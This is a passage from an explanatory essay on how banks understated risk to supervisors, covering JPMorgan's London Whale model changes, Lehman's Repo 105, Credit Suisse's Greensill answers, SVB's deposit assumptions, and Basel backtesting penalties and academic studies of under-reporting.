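The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion, and at the Senate hearing in 2013 Weiland agreed that the prediction had been accurate. Levin used it as proof that some risk models work. The match is striking, but it doesn't prove that, because the measure was meant to describe something close to the worst year in a hundred, in stressed markets, and credit markets in 2012 were fairly calm. If the portfolio could lose $6.2 billion in a mild year, the model may have understated the danger. The prediction was clearly closer to the truth than the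 people who called it garbage, but one result can't settle how accurate the model was.

Early in March, Martin-Artajo wrote to Drew that the measure was too high. He suggested doing what the office had already done with VaR, where new models were reducing RWA as planned. Hagan began work on a revised version, but it is unclear how much of it the bank adopted.

### Sorting trades by what they cost in capital

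The office had more success with dividing its derivatives between two trading books, which didn't require changing the models. Some of the derivatives covered a whole index of companies, while others covered only a tranche, a slice of the losses on an index. The tranches went into a book that was subject to the Comprehensive Risk Measure. The index contracts went into another, where a different model, the Incremental Risk Charge, set the capital. Moving a position between books could therefore change the capital the bank needed without changing the position itself.

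On 21 March Hagan sent colleagues an email with the subject line "Optimizing regulatory capital". He proposed that the bank combine the two books for the purpose of the calculation, and then divide them again in whatever way gave the lowest total charge. The division would be a "matter of labeling", and he thought the bank might be "leaving $6.3bn on the table" without it. (This has nothing to do with the $6.3 billion loss estimate, despite the identical figure.)

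In phone calls the bank recorded, several colleagues rebuked him for putting the idea in writing. Quantitative Research then helped him carry out much of it. At the end of March, the office initially split its positions between the books to minimise RWA. After that, positions had to stay in their assigned book, but the office could still put each new trade in whichever book would add less RWA.

Hagan had a plausible argument. He wrote that the new rules contained too many arbitrary multipliers to reflect the bank's risks sensibly, and that the calculation was "an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula". If so, a bank that picks the cheapest permitted label is like a taxpayer choosing the best filing status. He denied that this was regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging business to exploit gaps between rules.

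The supervisor treats RWA as a measure of risk, so when it falls, they are likely to conclude that the bank has become safer. A tax office, by contrast, doesn't conclude that someone has become poorer when their bill falls because they ticked a different box. Judging by what they objected to, Hagan's colleagues seem to have understood how the email would look to an outsider.

### When a model change is legitimate

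The office's staff did believe that the old VaR model overstated risk, and they had some evidence. Hagan told the subcommittee that losses should have exceeded the model's figure on at least five days in every hundred, but that the bank had not had one such day in the previous year. An accurate 95% model would produce twelve or thirteen such days in a 250-day year. If the days were independent, the chance of getting none would be less than one in 300,000. Bad days tend to cluster, which makes a year without any less surprising than that, but the record was still a good reason to look for a better model.

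The bank did nothing improper in wanting a new model, or even in expecting lower figures from it, because a model that overstates risk ties up capital and stops harmless trades. However, a clean record in 2011 was evidence only about the positions the bank held that year, and the portfolio was growing fast by the time the new model arrived.

The way JPMorgan made the change is hard to defend. Martin-Artajo asked for lower numbers rather than accurate ones. Hagan's written description called the new model "conservative" and left out the aim of reducing VaR. The bank also left out that aim when it later said it had developed the model to comply with Basel 2.5, the tougher rules on trading risk that followed the financial crisis. It switched models during a breach. It had already compared the two models, as the 44% estimate shows, and the office used the comparison as a reason to hurry, though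 the bank could have used it to work out how far to lower the limit.

JPMorgan's internal review of its models was also weaker than it appeared. When the OCC examined the bank's VaR models later in 2012, it found the bank was using 40 that its own reviewers had disapproved. The Chief Investment Office had used one model for several years without the required internal approval, because the model's developers never sent the Model Review Group the documents it asked for. The group had not reported this to senior management. The OCC called the bank's management of these models "an unsafe and unsound banking practice".

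JPMorgan told its supervisor, the OCC, about the January model change in routine emails, but the OCC didn't follow up. This differs from the bank's claim that the portfolio was shrinking, because here the OCC had the essential fact. An examiner who reads that a new model is about to eliminate a breach should need little more prompting to investigate, though the bank can be criticised for mentioning such a large change only in routine messages.

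The subcommittee recommended that supervisors investigate when a bank adopts a model that sharply lowers its measured risk. This is a good rule, mainly because it is easy to apply. An examiner can notice that VaR has halved without judging which model is better, and can then ask for both sets of results and a list of what the desk has bought since. The rule would have applied in January 2012 and might have applied again in September, when JPMorgan introduced a third model that reduced VaR by about 20%. The subcommittee did not look into the reasons for that change, and it may have been a real improvement. Levin complained that regulators did not object to any of these changes at the time.

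A bank could get round the rule by lowering VaR gradually, since five revisions that each cut it by 10% reduce it by about 41% in total. The rule would also miss Hagan's sorting of trades, which lowered the capital charge without a new model. It helps to ask for a figure that no model can change, such as the amount of debt the contracts cover. This figure doesn't distinguish a close hedge from a reckless bet, but it was tripling in early 2012 as JPMorgan's positions grew.

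In his letter, Levin wanted to go further by having regulators push banks towards standardised models, with much less freedom to design their own. If every bank had to use the same model, a trader couldn't have it redesigned to show less risk. But any mistake in the model would affect every bank, and banks would still have a reason to look for positions for which it required too little capital.

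## Lehman Brothers, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank: three other routes to a misleading report

JPMorgan lowered its reported risk by changing the model that measured it. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, did so by moving tens of billions of dollars of securities off its books at the end of each quarter and taking them back about a week later. In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy case reconstructed the practice from internal emails, accounting records and interviews with staff.

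### Lehman: selling securities for a week

In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm that needs cash for a few days exchanges securities for cash and promises to repay the cash with interest and take the securities back on a set date. The lender usually wants securities worth somewhat more than the cash, and the difference is called the haircut. A repo works as a loan, so the borrower normally keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records the cash as a debt.

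Lehman borrowed this way too, but it treated one group of repos differently and called them Repo 105. For each $100 of cash, it handed over at least $105 of bonds, a bigger haircut than usual for such bonds, and cited that haircut to justify booking the deal as a sale. It did the same with shares at $108, and Valukas counts both kinds as Repo 105. The securities left the balance sheet and no debt for the cash appeared on it, although Lehman had to buy the securities back, usually within seven to ten days.

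The point was to lower leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its equity (its owners' money). When leverage is high, a small fall in the value of the assets is enough to wipe out the owners. Suppose a firm has $300 billion of assets and $20 billion of equity. Just before the quarter ends, it raises $40 billion against securities and uses the cash to pay off other debts.

| | Booked as an ordinary repo | Booked as a sale |
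|---|---|---|
| Assets before the deal | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Assets once the cash arrives | $340 billion | $300 billion |
| Assets after paying off other debts | $300 billion | $260 billion |
| Leverage on reporting day | 15 | 13 |

The sale alone doesn't change the firm's total assets, because cash replaces the securities. The total drops when the firm uses the cash to pay down debt. A few days into the new quarter, it borrows $40 billion again and buys the securities back, and its total assets return to their earlier level.

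Lehman published a ratio it called net leverage, which excluded some assets and divided the rest by tangible equity (roughly, the owners' money minus goodwill and other intangible assets). Valukas's figures for Lehman's last three reported quarters show the effect.

| Quarter-end | Repo 105 | Tangible equity | Net leverage as reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | $23.1 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
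| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | $25.7 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | $27.2 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In May 2008, Lehman's ratio of 12.1 and tangible equity of $27.2 billion implied net assets of about $329 billion. Adding back the $50.4 billion removed through Repo 105 brings net assets to $379 billion, or 13.9 times tangible equity. Repo 105 lowered the ratio by 1.7 to 1.9, and Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had written in its working papers that a change of 0.1 was usually material, meaning large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts.

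That spring Lehman told credit rating agencies that it had cut its leverage sharply, and the same figures support that claim. Between February and May the leverage ratio fell by 3.3 as reported and by 3.4 with the missing securities added back. Repo 105 made leverage look lower in each quarter, but it did not create the fall between them.

Lehman had a strong motive to report lower leverage. From the middle of 2007 investors wanted investment banks to reduce it, and a lower credit rating would have forced Lehman to hand its trading partners more collateral. Many of its property assets and corporate loans were hard to sell without a large loss, and selling them cheaply would have raised doubts about the values it had put on the rest. Lehman could not find partners willing to take these assets in Repo 105 deals, so it used easily sold securities instead, and the hard-to-sell assets stayed on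 its books.

### Who knew about Repo 105

Investors saw the quarter-end ratio but nothing that would have led them to Repo 105. Martin Kelly, Lehman's former global financial controller, told Valukas that even a careful reader of its public filings would not have found it. The filings would have led readers away from it, because Lehman stated in them that it treated its repos as financing. On an earnings call in March 2008, Lehman's finance chief, Erin Callan, said the firm was trying to be very open about its balance sheet. She attributed the lower leverage to sales of hard-to-trade assets and didn't mention Repo 105.

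Lehman gave the rating agencies private presentations in May and June 2008, but these also left out Repo 105. Analysts at all three main agencies told Valukas that they had never heard of the practice. They disagreed about how much it mattered. Fitch's analyst thought it "sounded like fraud" and considered the amounts material. The analyst at Standard & Poor's, which tracked Lehman's leverage only at quarter-ends, would have wanted to know about it. Moody's analyst would have too, although net leverage drove few of the agency's ratings.

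Lehman's supervisors were no better informed. None of the seven staff Valukas asked at the SEC, its main supervisor, knew of Repo 105, and neither did officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president at the time, could not recall hearing of it and said it would have been "a huge issue" at a bank that the New York Fed supervised. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw a savings bank that Lehman owned, reviewed the group's repos on a visit in 2008, but its account of them contained nothing about deals booked as sales.

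Matthew Eichner, one of the SEC officials, said his team put little weight on leverage for complicated firms, so knowing the volume of Repo 105 would not have alerted them that something was terribly wrong. He was right that a leverage ratio treats a dollar of Treasury bonds like a dollar of doubtful property loans. But a supervisor who found out that a firm was paying extra to hide $50 billion for a week would still have learned something about the firm, even if he gave the ratio little weight.

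### What Valukas could prove about Lehman

The evidence of the firm's purpose is unusually strong. Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo, which could have raised the same money from largely the same partners with the same securities. Lehman's use of it rose sharply at quarter-ends. In February 2008 the head of one trading group asked for another $2 billion of reductions, through Repo 105 or real sales, and added, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president that June, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in April and later ordered the firm to halve its use.

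Lehman also had internal rules that the amount of Repo 105 at quarter-end should not exceed 120% of the daily average, and that some Repo 105 should continue all quarter. Ed Grieb, a former financial controller, said the rules were meant to ensure that the deals had a legitimate business purpose. Valukas could find no reason for the rules except to avoid attention, and Lehman didn't follow them. He concluded that Lehman had manipulated its balance sheet intentionally and "for deceptive appearances".

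He was more careful about individuals. He found enough evidence for "colorable" claims, ones a court could reasonably hear, against some senior officers for breaching their duties to the company and against Ernst & Young for negligence. It was not his job to decide whether witnesses were telling the truth. Several executives remembered the programme but not its size, although internal reports had regularly shown them the amounts. McDade first denied knowing that it had ever passed $20 billion, but said in a second interview that he had known the volumes.

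Valukas also left open whether booking the deals as sales satisfied the American accounting standard. Lehman had not found an American law firm willing to support that treatment. It relied instead on an opinion under English law from Linklaters, a London firm, and sent securities from its American companies to its London broker so the deals could take place there. Valukas argued that even if the bookkeeping was correct, the accounts could still mislead because Lehman did not disclose what it was doing.

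Kaushik Amin, who ran one of the trading groups, told him that nobody outside would have cared, since the securities were safe and easy to sell. Amin may have believed this, but Lehman chose to publish the ratio and spent considerable money to improve it.

### Year-end at the largest banks

Banks continued window dressing after Lehman. Regulators require extra capital from global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), the banks whose failure would do most damage to the world's financial system. Each bank's score places it in a bucket that determines how much extra capital it needs, and banks have calculated much of the score from their position at the end of the year. A bank just above the threshold for a bucket can lower its capital requirement by being smaller on 31 December.

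In *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a study of banks around the world, Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found that at year-end G-SIBs cut the exposures that count towards the score roughly twice as much as other banks did, then reversed the cuts early in the new year. The pattern was strongest among G-SIBs that were close to a threshold or already faced a high surcharge.

The other banks also shrank, though they had no surcharge to avoid, so some of the year-end dip must have ordinary causes. In *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) tried to separate the surcharge's effect from these ordinary causes for derivatives that banks trade directly with their clients and each other. They compared changes across groups of banks over the same period, so that influences common to all of them would cancel out. They estimate that the surcharge rules account for around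 half of the year-end fall, or 3% to 5% of worldwide activity.

The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disputes that its members systematically window-dress. It examined American data from 2018 to 2023 and found no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" that they do. The Forum has an interest in the answer because its members pay the surcharge, and "incontrovertible" is a very high standard for a statistical study. But a pattern across many banks cannot show why one bank let a particular contract lapse in December, and clients may simply want fewer trades over the holidays.

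Supervisors can address this practice without establishing anyone's motives. *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”* (The Full FX, 2024) reports that in March 2024 the Committee called the practice "unacceptable" and proposed that banks report averages over the year. Suppose the invented firm above had to report its average over a 91-day quarter. A seven-day dip from $300 billion to $260 billion would lower the reported figure only to about $297 billion, which would hardly be worth the cost.

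### Credit Suisse: asking Greensill

Lehman's staff knew what they were leaving out, but Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, gave its supervisor wrong answers about a business it did not understand very well itself. In March 2021 it abruptly closed four funds in which clients had invested about $10 billion. It had described the funds to those clients as low-risk. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA (2023), announced the results of its investigation in February 2023.

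The funds invested in supply-chain finance, in which a finance company pays a supplier early, at a discount, and later collects the full price from the supplier's customer. If the customer has ninety days to pay $100 for goods, the finance company might pay the supplier $98 straight away. It earns $2 for waiting and for taking the risk that the customer won't pay. Here the finance company was Greensill, the business of the Australian financier Lex Greensill. It bundled the customers' debts into securities and passed them to the Credit Suisse funds, with insurance that would cover most of the debts if customers failed to pay.

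This can be a fairly safe business if the goods exist, the customer is sound and the insurance is good, but Credit Suisse had little means of checking. FINMA found that Greensill, not the bank, selected and reviewed the debts, and that Greensill also arranged the insurance in its own name. Over time Greensill began to pass on "future claims", which were payments a company expected for business it had not yet done. Some of the companies it financed this way had doubtful credit. The funds were by then lending against business that might never happen, and Credit Suisse did not at first understand what the change meant.

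Credit Suisse had plenty of warnings about Greensill. In 2018 another fund provider that worked with Greensill closed a fund, which prompted questions at Credit Suisse. Journalists approached the bank's executives several times. When Greensill wanted a loan to tide it over until a planned stock-market listing, the responsible risk manager at the bank listed the dangers in Greensill's business and recommended refusing. A senior manager overruled him. FINMA also repeatedly asked the bank's leadership critical questions about Greensill.

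Credit Suisse assigned critical questions to employees responsible for the Greensill relationship, who would have had to tell FINMA that their own business was in trouble. They also lacked the facts, so the bank repeatedly asked Lex Greensill and relied on his answers. He had at least as much reason to be reassuring, since he needed the funds' money and hoped to list his company. FINMA concluded that, as a result, the bank had made "partly false and overly positive statements" to it about how the debts were selected and how exposed the funds were to certain debtors.

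FINMA thought the answers came from a large bank with its own risk department, but they came partly from Greensill, the company it was worried about. To answer some of FINMA's questions honestly, the bank might have had to say it didn't know. That would have been embarrassing for a fund manager, but it would have told FINMA more than Greensill's assurances did.

FINMA found that Credit Suisse had seriously breached its duties on risk management and organisation. It ordered the bank's executive board to regularly review about 500 of the most important business relationships and to have the responsibilities of about 600 senior managers put in writing. The bank's chief executive, Ulrich Körner, said FINMA had reinforced many findings of an independent review that the board had started itself, according to Sharecast's *Credit Suisse seriously breached supervisory obligations in Greensill dealings*.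 The bank also pointed out that FINMA had not confiscated any profits, according to Burroughes (2023), in *Regulator Concludes Actions Against Credit Suisse Over Greensill Saga*.

FINMA did not accuse the bank of deliberately lying. It attributed the false statements to who had handled the questions and where they had got their answers. Its announcement does not quote the answers or name the people who wrote them. An employee could honestly repeat a wrong figure for a debtor if the figure came from Greensill. An honest mistake about the bank's own part in choosing the debts is harder to imagine, though an error about Greensill's selection methods would be easier to excuse.

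Proving a case against an individual is even harder. FINMA opened proceedings against four former managers, and it can ban someone for up to five years from senior posts at the firms it supervises. To impose a ban, it must show that the person breached a duty and directly caused the serious violation, not just that they held a high position in the bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank: deposits that would stay longer

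Silicon Valley Bank's supervisor heard about the questionable assumption before the bank adopted it. The Californian bank served technology start-ups and their investors, grew to more than $200 billion of assets, and failed on 10 March 2023 after a run by depositors. In a review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure a textbook case of mismanagement and blamed its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

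Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into fixed-rate bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise because new bonds pay more. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains two ways a bank can measure its exposure to rate changes. The first estimates how much the bank's interest income would change, generally over the next year. The second, economic value of equity, covers the whole life of the bank's assets and debts. The bank calculates today's value of all the payments it expects to receive and subtracts today's value of all the payments it expects to make. It then repeats the calculation with interest rates, say, one percentage point higher to see how much the value falls.

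Deposits are the difficult part. Customers can withdraw most of them at any time, but many leave their money for years and earn little or no interest. Such deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise. If the market rate is 5% and a customer will keep $100 in the bank at no interest for five years, the bank's debt is worth about $78 today. If the customer will withdraw the money after one year, the debt is worth about $95. The longer a bank assumes its deposits will stay, the more they appear to protect it against rising rates.

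A hypothetical bank with $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of deposits shows how much depends on this. Its economic value is $10 billion, and its own limit on losses from a one-point rise in rates is 15% of that. Bankers summarise the timing of payments as a duration, in years, and value falls by roughly 1% for each year of duration when rates rise by a point. The assets have a duration of four years.

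| Effect of a one-point rise in rates | Deposits assumed to have a duration of two years | Deposits assumed to have a duration of three years |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of the assets | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Fall in the value of the deposits the bank owes | $1.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Loss of economic value | $2.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Share of the $10 billion lost | 22% | 13% |
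| The 15% limit | Breached | Met |

The bank owns the same bonds in both columns and owes the same customers the same money.

Silicon Valley Bank had been over its limits for most of the period since September 2020. In April 2022 it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, relying on a consultant's study and its own analysis. This reduced the calculated mismatch between assets and deposits and ended the breach, but the Federal Reserve's reviewers observed that the bank had not removed any risk. They considered the assumption poorly supported. Many of the deposits were recent, so there was little history, and the bank's customers were unlike those of other banks. Rates were also rising fast, which gives depositors a reason to move their money sooner.

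Customers moved money out of accounts that paid no interest, rates kept rising, and Silicon Valley Bank's measure of interest-rate risk went over its limit again. Meanwhile, the bank had increased its actual exposure by removing hedges that protected its income against higher rates. It started removing them in March 2022 and had none left by July, because managers were more worried that rates would fall and reduce the bank's profits.

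### What the Federal Reserve saw

The Federal Reserve's examiners had the most important information about Silicon Valley Bank. They could see the limit breaches in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, and in 2020 one examiner proposed advising the bank about its failure to act on them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, an internal report for the last quarter of 2021 noted that the bank was over its limit. In June 2022 another internal report listed it among the banks with the largest unrealised losses on securities relative to their capital.

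The bank discussed the longer deposit assumption with its supervisors in January 2022, three months before the change. In April it gave them a list of gaps in how it managed interest-rate risk, including poor data and too few scenarios. The supervisors recorded no concerns at that point and did not change their plans for the year. They had considered a full examination of interest-rate risk in 2022 but put it off until the third quarter of 2023 to examine governance and cash first. In the earlier examinations, one person had covered interest rates and investments, and sometimes other subjects, in two or three weeks.

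Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors finally objected in November 2022, because of the income measure. The bank's model had predicted that higher rates would raise its interest income, but that income was falling. On 15 November the supervisors told the bank that its simulations were unreliable. They had also decided to lower its rating for market risk from "satisfactory", but the bank failed before they sent the letter.

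Some people inside the bank knew less than the Federal Reserve did. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that managers told the full board that the bank had been over its limit for years. The overall risk statement the board approved included only the income measure, which for a long time was the more reassuring measure.

The bank's motive is uncertain. The reviewers described the change as a response to the breaches, and the timing fits. The bank did something similar in October 2022, when it was failing its own test of whether it had enough cash for a crisis. It changed two assumptions, which reduced the cash it needed by about $8 billion and $5 billion. The reviewers wrote that management's intent in that case was "not clear", although they thought supervisors could reasonably have objected.

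Nothing in the review proves that the managers disbelieved their deposit assumption. They had paid for an outside study and told the supervisor what they planned to do. They also removed the hedges, which would have been strange if they secretly expected higher rates to cause the bank to fail. They may have been too easily convinced because they wanted the breach to go away. Whether or not they were sincere, an examiner could have challenged the assumption in January 2022 by asking how long the bank's newest depositors had kept their money there.

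## Basel's penalty for under-reported risk, and what studies of many banks found

A supervisor who doubts a bank's assumption about its deposits, like Silicon Valley Bank's, may wait years to learn whether it was right. Trading models are easier to check, because a trading desk makes or loses money every day and the bank can compare each loss with the figure its model produced. In 1996 the Basel Committee introduced a penalty based on this comparison, which requires a bank to hold more capital if its losses exceed its reported value-at-risk (VaR) too often. Economists have since used the same record of losses to look for under-reporting across many banks.

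### The multiplier

Under the 1996 rules, a bank with an approved model calculates its VaR at 99% confidence over ten trading days. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets the capital charge at the previous day's VaR or three times the average VaR of the last sixty business days, whichever is higher. The second figure is higher unless VaR suddenly more than triples.

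Banks complained that a multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee kept the multiplier at three because extreme market moves are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, and past prices can be a poor guide to future ones. VaR also generally leaves out trading during the day.

Backtesting can raise the multiplier. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the past 250 or so trading days. An exception is a day on which it lost more than its one-day VaR.

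| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The increases are meant to correct a shortfall in capital more than to punish the bank. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that a model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a bell curve, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so the bank needs about 14% more capital. Raising the base multiplier of three by 14% adds roughly 0.4, which is the increase for five exceptions.

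A bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase only by proving that its model is sound. In the red zone, the supervisor should raise the multiplier automatically. The Basel Committee allowed an exemption only in the most extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden and lasting change in how markets behave.

Any cut-off will misclassify some banks. An accurate model has five or more exceptions in 10.8% of 250-day samples. A model that covers losses on only 97% of days has fewer than five in 12.8% of samples, even though its VaR is about a fifth too low if returns follow a bell curve. If the yellow zone began at seven exceptions instead of five, it would flag only 1.4% of accurate models but miss 37.5% of those with 97% coverage.

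### What a false report costs the bank

Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million all year. If it reports honestly, it needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $50 million, it needs $150 million at first, and at most $200 million after backtesting raises its multiplier. Even at the top multiplier of four, this bank needs less capital by reporting any figure below $75 million than by reporting honestly.

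The table also shows the number of exceptions such a bank should expect, assuming daily results follow a bell curve and the bank understates its one-day VaR by the same proportion.

| Reported VaR | Capital at first | Expected exceptions in a year | Capital after backtesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $300 million | 2 or 3 | $300 million |
| $90 million | $270 million | 4 or 5 | $270 million or $306 million |
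| $80 million | $240 million | 8 | $300 million |
| $75 million | $225 million | 10 | $300 million |
| $50 million | $150 million | About 30 | $200 million |

If a bank reports between $75 million and $100 million, the rule works roughly as the Committee intended and brings the bank's capital back to about $300 million. An honest bank would have held that much from the start, however, so the dishonest bank still held less capital while its exceptions were accumulating. A bank that reports less than $75 million holds less than an honest bank even after the penalty.

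The example leaves out the supervisor's strongest penalty, which is to stop the bank from using its model. The bank would then have to use the standard formulas, which often require much more capital. Thirty exceptions in a year would give a supervisor strong reason to do this, although the 1996 rules left the decision to the supervisor.

It also leaves out stressed VaR, a second charge that Basel added after the financial crisis. A bank that understates recent market volatility would lower its ordinary VaR but not its stressed VaR, so it would save a smaller share of its total requirement. A bank that left positions out of the model would lower both.

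The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, which sets out the current rules, has banks apply a multiplier of 1.5 to 2.0 to a measure based on expected shortfall. The maximum penalty is still a one-third increase in the multiplier. The bigger change is that each trading desk must now pass its own backtest. A desk with more than twelve exceptions in a year at the 99% level must use the standard formulas for all its positions. Under the bell-curve assumption, a desk that reported less than about 70% of its true VaR should expect to fail, which would rule out the most profitable level of under-reporting in the table.

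A day also counts as an exception if the bank can't produce that day's VaR or profit figure. This rule is sensible because a bank could otherwise reduce its exception count by losing data.

### When lying pays

A bank has no financial incentive to lie when the chance of detection (*p*) multiplied by the penalty (*F*) is greater than the gain from lying (*G*), or *p* × *F* > *G*. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) connects this reasoning about bank reports to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment.

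In the example above, the bank's gain from reporting $50 million is the cost it avoids by not holding another $150 million of capital. The capital itself doesn't count as a gain, because it would still belong to the bank's owners. Suppose each dollar of capital costs the bank 10 cents a year more than a borrowed dollar. The false report then saves $15 million a year. The top multiplier adds $50 million of capital, which costs $5 million a year, so lying pays even if detection is certain. To deter this bank, the supervisor needs a separate penalty, which must be more than $50 million if the chance of detection is 30%.

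Capital also costs more in a crisis, when investors are reluctant to put money into a weak bank. A dollar of capital might then cost the bank 30 cents a year instead of 10, and the lie would be worth $45 million in the first year. By the time the exceptions have raised the multiplier, the crisis may be over and capital cheap again. Begley and colleagues see this as a flaw in Basel's design, because the penalty doesn't increase in bad times, when the temptation to under-report is greatest.

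Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, derived a better penalty. In her model, the bank knows how likely its investment is to fail. The regulator sees only the bank's report, sets capital according to it, and imposes a penalty if the investment fails. A bank with a fairly safe investment will rarely face the penalty, so the penalty has to be very large. If the bank cares only about average results and the chance of failure is 10%, each dollar it could save by reporting slightly less risk requires an extra $10 of penalty on failure. If the chance is 1%, the extra penalty is $100.

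So a bank that reports low risk and then fails should pay more than one that admitted to high risk and failed. But a regulator can't collect more than a failed bank has, which limits how large penalties can be. Banks that dislike risk need smaller penalties to keep them honest. Using data on 19 banks between 2002 and 2016, Sizova concluded that Basel's penalties would suit banks that dislike risk more than real banks do.

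She also objected that the newer Basel rules halved the penalties. The largest increase in the multiplier did fall from 1.00 to 0.50, but the basic multiplier also fell, from 3 to 1.5. This weakens her objection, because the largest penalty still raises the multiplier by a third.

### How monitoring can leave a regulator with less information

Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, show why it can backfire for a regulator to always look at everything a bank knows. A bank decides which analyses to carry out, and if it expects the regulator to use an analysis against it, it may choose not to do it.

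In their example, a bank owes its lenders $1. It has $1 in cash and some other assets, and it can spend the cash on a project that will pay either $2 or nothing. There are four equally likely situations, and nobody knows in advance which one is real.

| Situation | Chance that the project succeeds | Bank's other assets | Average gain to owners and lenders together | Average gain to the bank's owners |
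|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $0.30 | –$0.80 | –$0.17 |
| B | 40% | $0.30 | –$0.20 | $0.22 |
| C | 40% | $0.80 | –$0.20 | –$0.08 |
| D | 80% | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The regulator wants the project to go ahead only in D. The owners also want it in B, because the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed there. In C the bank has more assets of its own to lose, so the owners would rather not take the risk.

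The bank can do a detailed analysis, which identifies the situation, or a rough one, which shows only whether the situation is A. Suppose the regulator sees every analysis the bank does. After a detailed analysis, the regulator approves the project only in D, and the owners gain 15 cents on average. After a rough one, it approves the project whenever A is ruled out, because the project's average value across the other three situations is positive. The owners then gain 18.5 cents on average, so the bank does only the rough analysis. As a result, the bank also goes ahead in C, where the project is bad for the owners and everyone else.

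If the regulator looks only at the rough analysis, the bank does both analyses, shows the regulator the rough one, and uses the detailed one to avoid C. The bank still goes ahead in B, but the average total gain rises from 5 cents to 10, so the regulator gets a better result by looking at less information.

If the bank instead owes only 80 cents, its owners have less to gain by pushing losses onto lenders. They then prefer the detailed analysis even if the regulator will see it, so the regulator should look at everything. More generally, Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when the bank gains either a lot or very little from knowing more, and that lighter monitoring can be better when the gain is in between.

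The example depends on the regulator being unable to order the detailed analysis, but a real supervisor can require a bank to run particular models and tests. It is much harder to require staff to investigate a suspicion they would rather not confirm. The bank in the example never lies, so a heavier penalty for false reports wouldn't help.

### Weak banks and broken limits

Begley and colleagues looked for under-reporting in the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Their 497 observations each covered one bank in one quarter. They asked whether a bank had more exceptions after its equity fell.

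A weak bank may really take more or less risk than a strong one, so a low VaR doesn't prove that a bank under-reported its risk. Counting exceptions, the days when a bank loses more than its VaR, avoids this problem because an accurate 99% VaR should average about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, however risky the positions are. A bank that has exceptions more often than that has reported too low a figure, been unlucky, or used a bad model.

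The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to what accurate models would produce. But when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. This is a large fall in equity, from about 5.2% of assets to 3.2% for the median bank in the sample. Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with this much less equity under-reported its VaR by about 20%.

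The comparison allowed for permanent differences between banks, such as a better modelling team, and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. The effect was more than twice as large at banks with large trading businesses, which had more to gain. In 2008 the VaR-based charge equalled 4.1% of the banks' main regulatory capital on average, and 13.3% at the bank where it was highest.

They also used the jumps in Basel's multiplier. The fifth exception in a year raises it by 0.40, while each later one adds only 0.10 to 0.15. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters still has a good chance of staying in the green zone if it is careful. A bank with four or more will probably end up in the yellow zone anyway, so it loses less by under-reporting.

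Banks with up to three recent exceptions averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. The effect of low equity also appeared stronger in the second group. Another explanation is that banks with many exceptions may have bad models, and will keep having exceptions until they fix them. Begley and colleagues replied that model quality shouldn't change sharply between three and four exceptions, and they found no similar jump when they tried other cut-offs. But only 24 observations fell into the higher group, so the evidence is weak.

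### Bad luck and stale models

The most serious alternative explanation is that banks' models were out of date. Banks usually base VaR on one to three years of past prices. If that period was calm and markets suddenly become twice as volatile, an honest bank's VaR will be half what it should be. The bank will then have about 30 exceptions in a year under the bell-curve assumption, as many as the bank in the earlier example that deliberately reported half its risk.

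Exceptions in the sample averaged 0.09 per quarter in 2002–2006, rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis in 2007–2009, and fell to 0.15 in 2010–2013. UBS had 25 in a single quarter. The events that made models fail also reduced banks' equity, so a bank with large holdings of mortgage securities might have lost capital and had a run of exceptions without hiding anything.

Begley and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out. They dropped 2007, when volatility first jumped, to give banks time to update their models. They dropped the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers failed. They also controlled for each bank's recent exceptions, its mix of trading risks, and how closely its share price followed mortgage securities. The link between low equity and exceptions remained each time.

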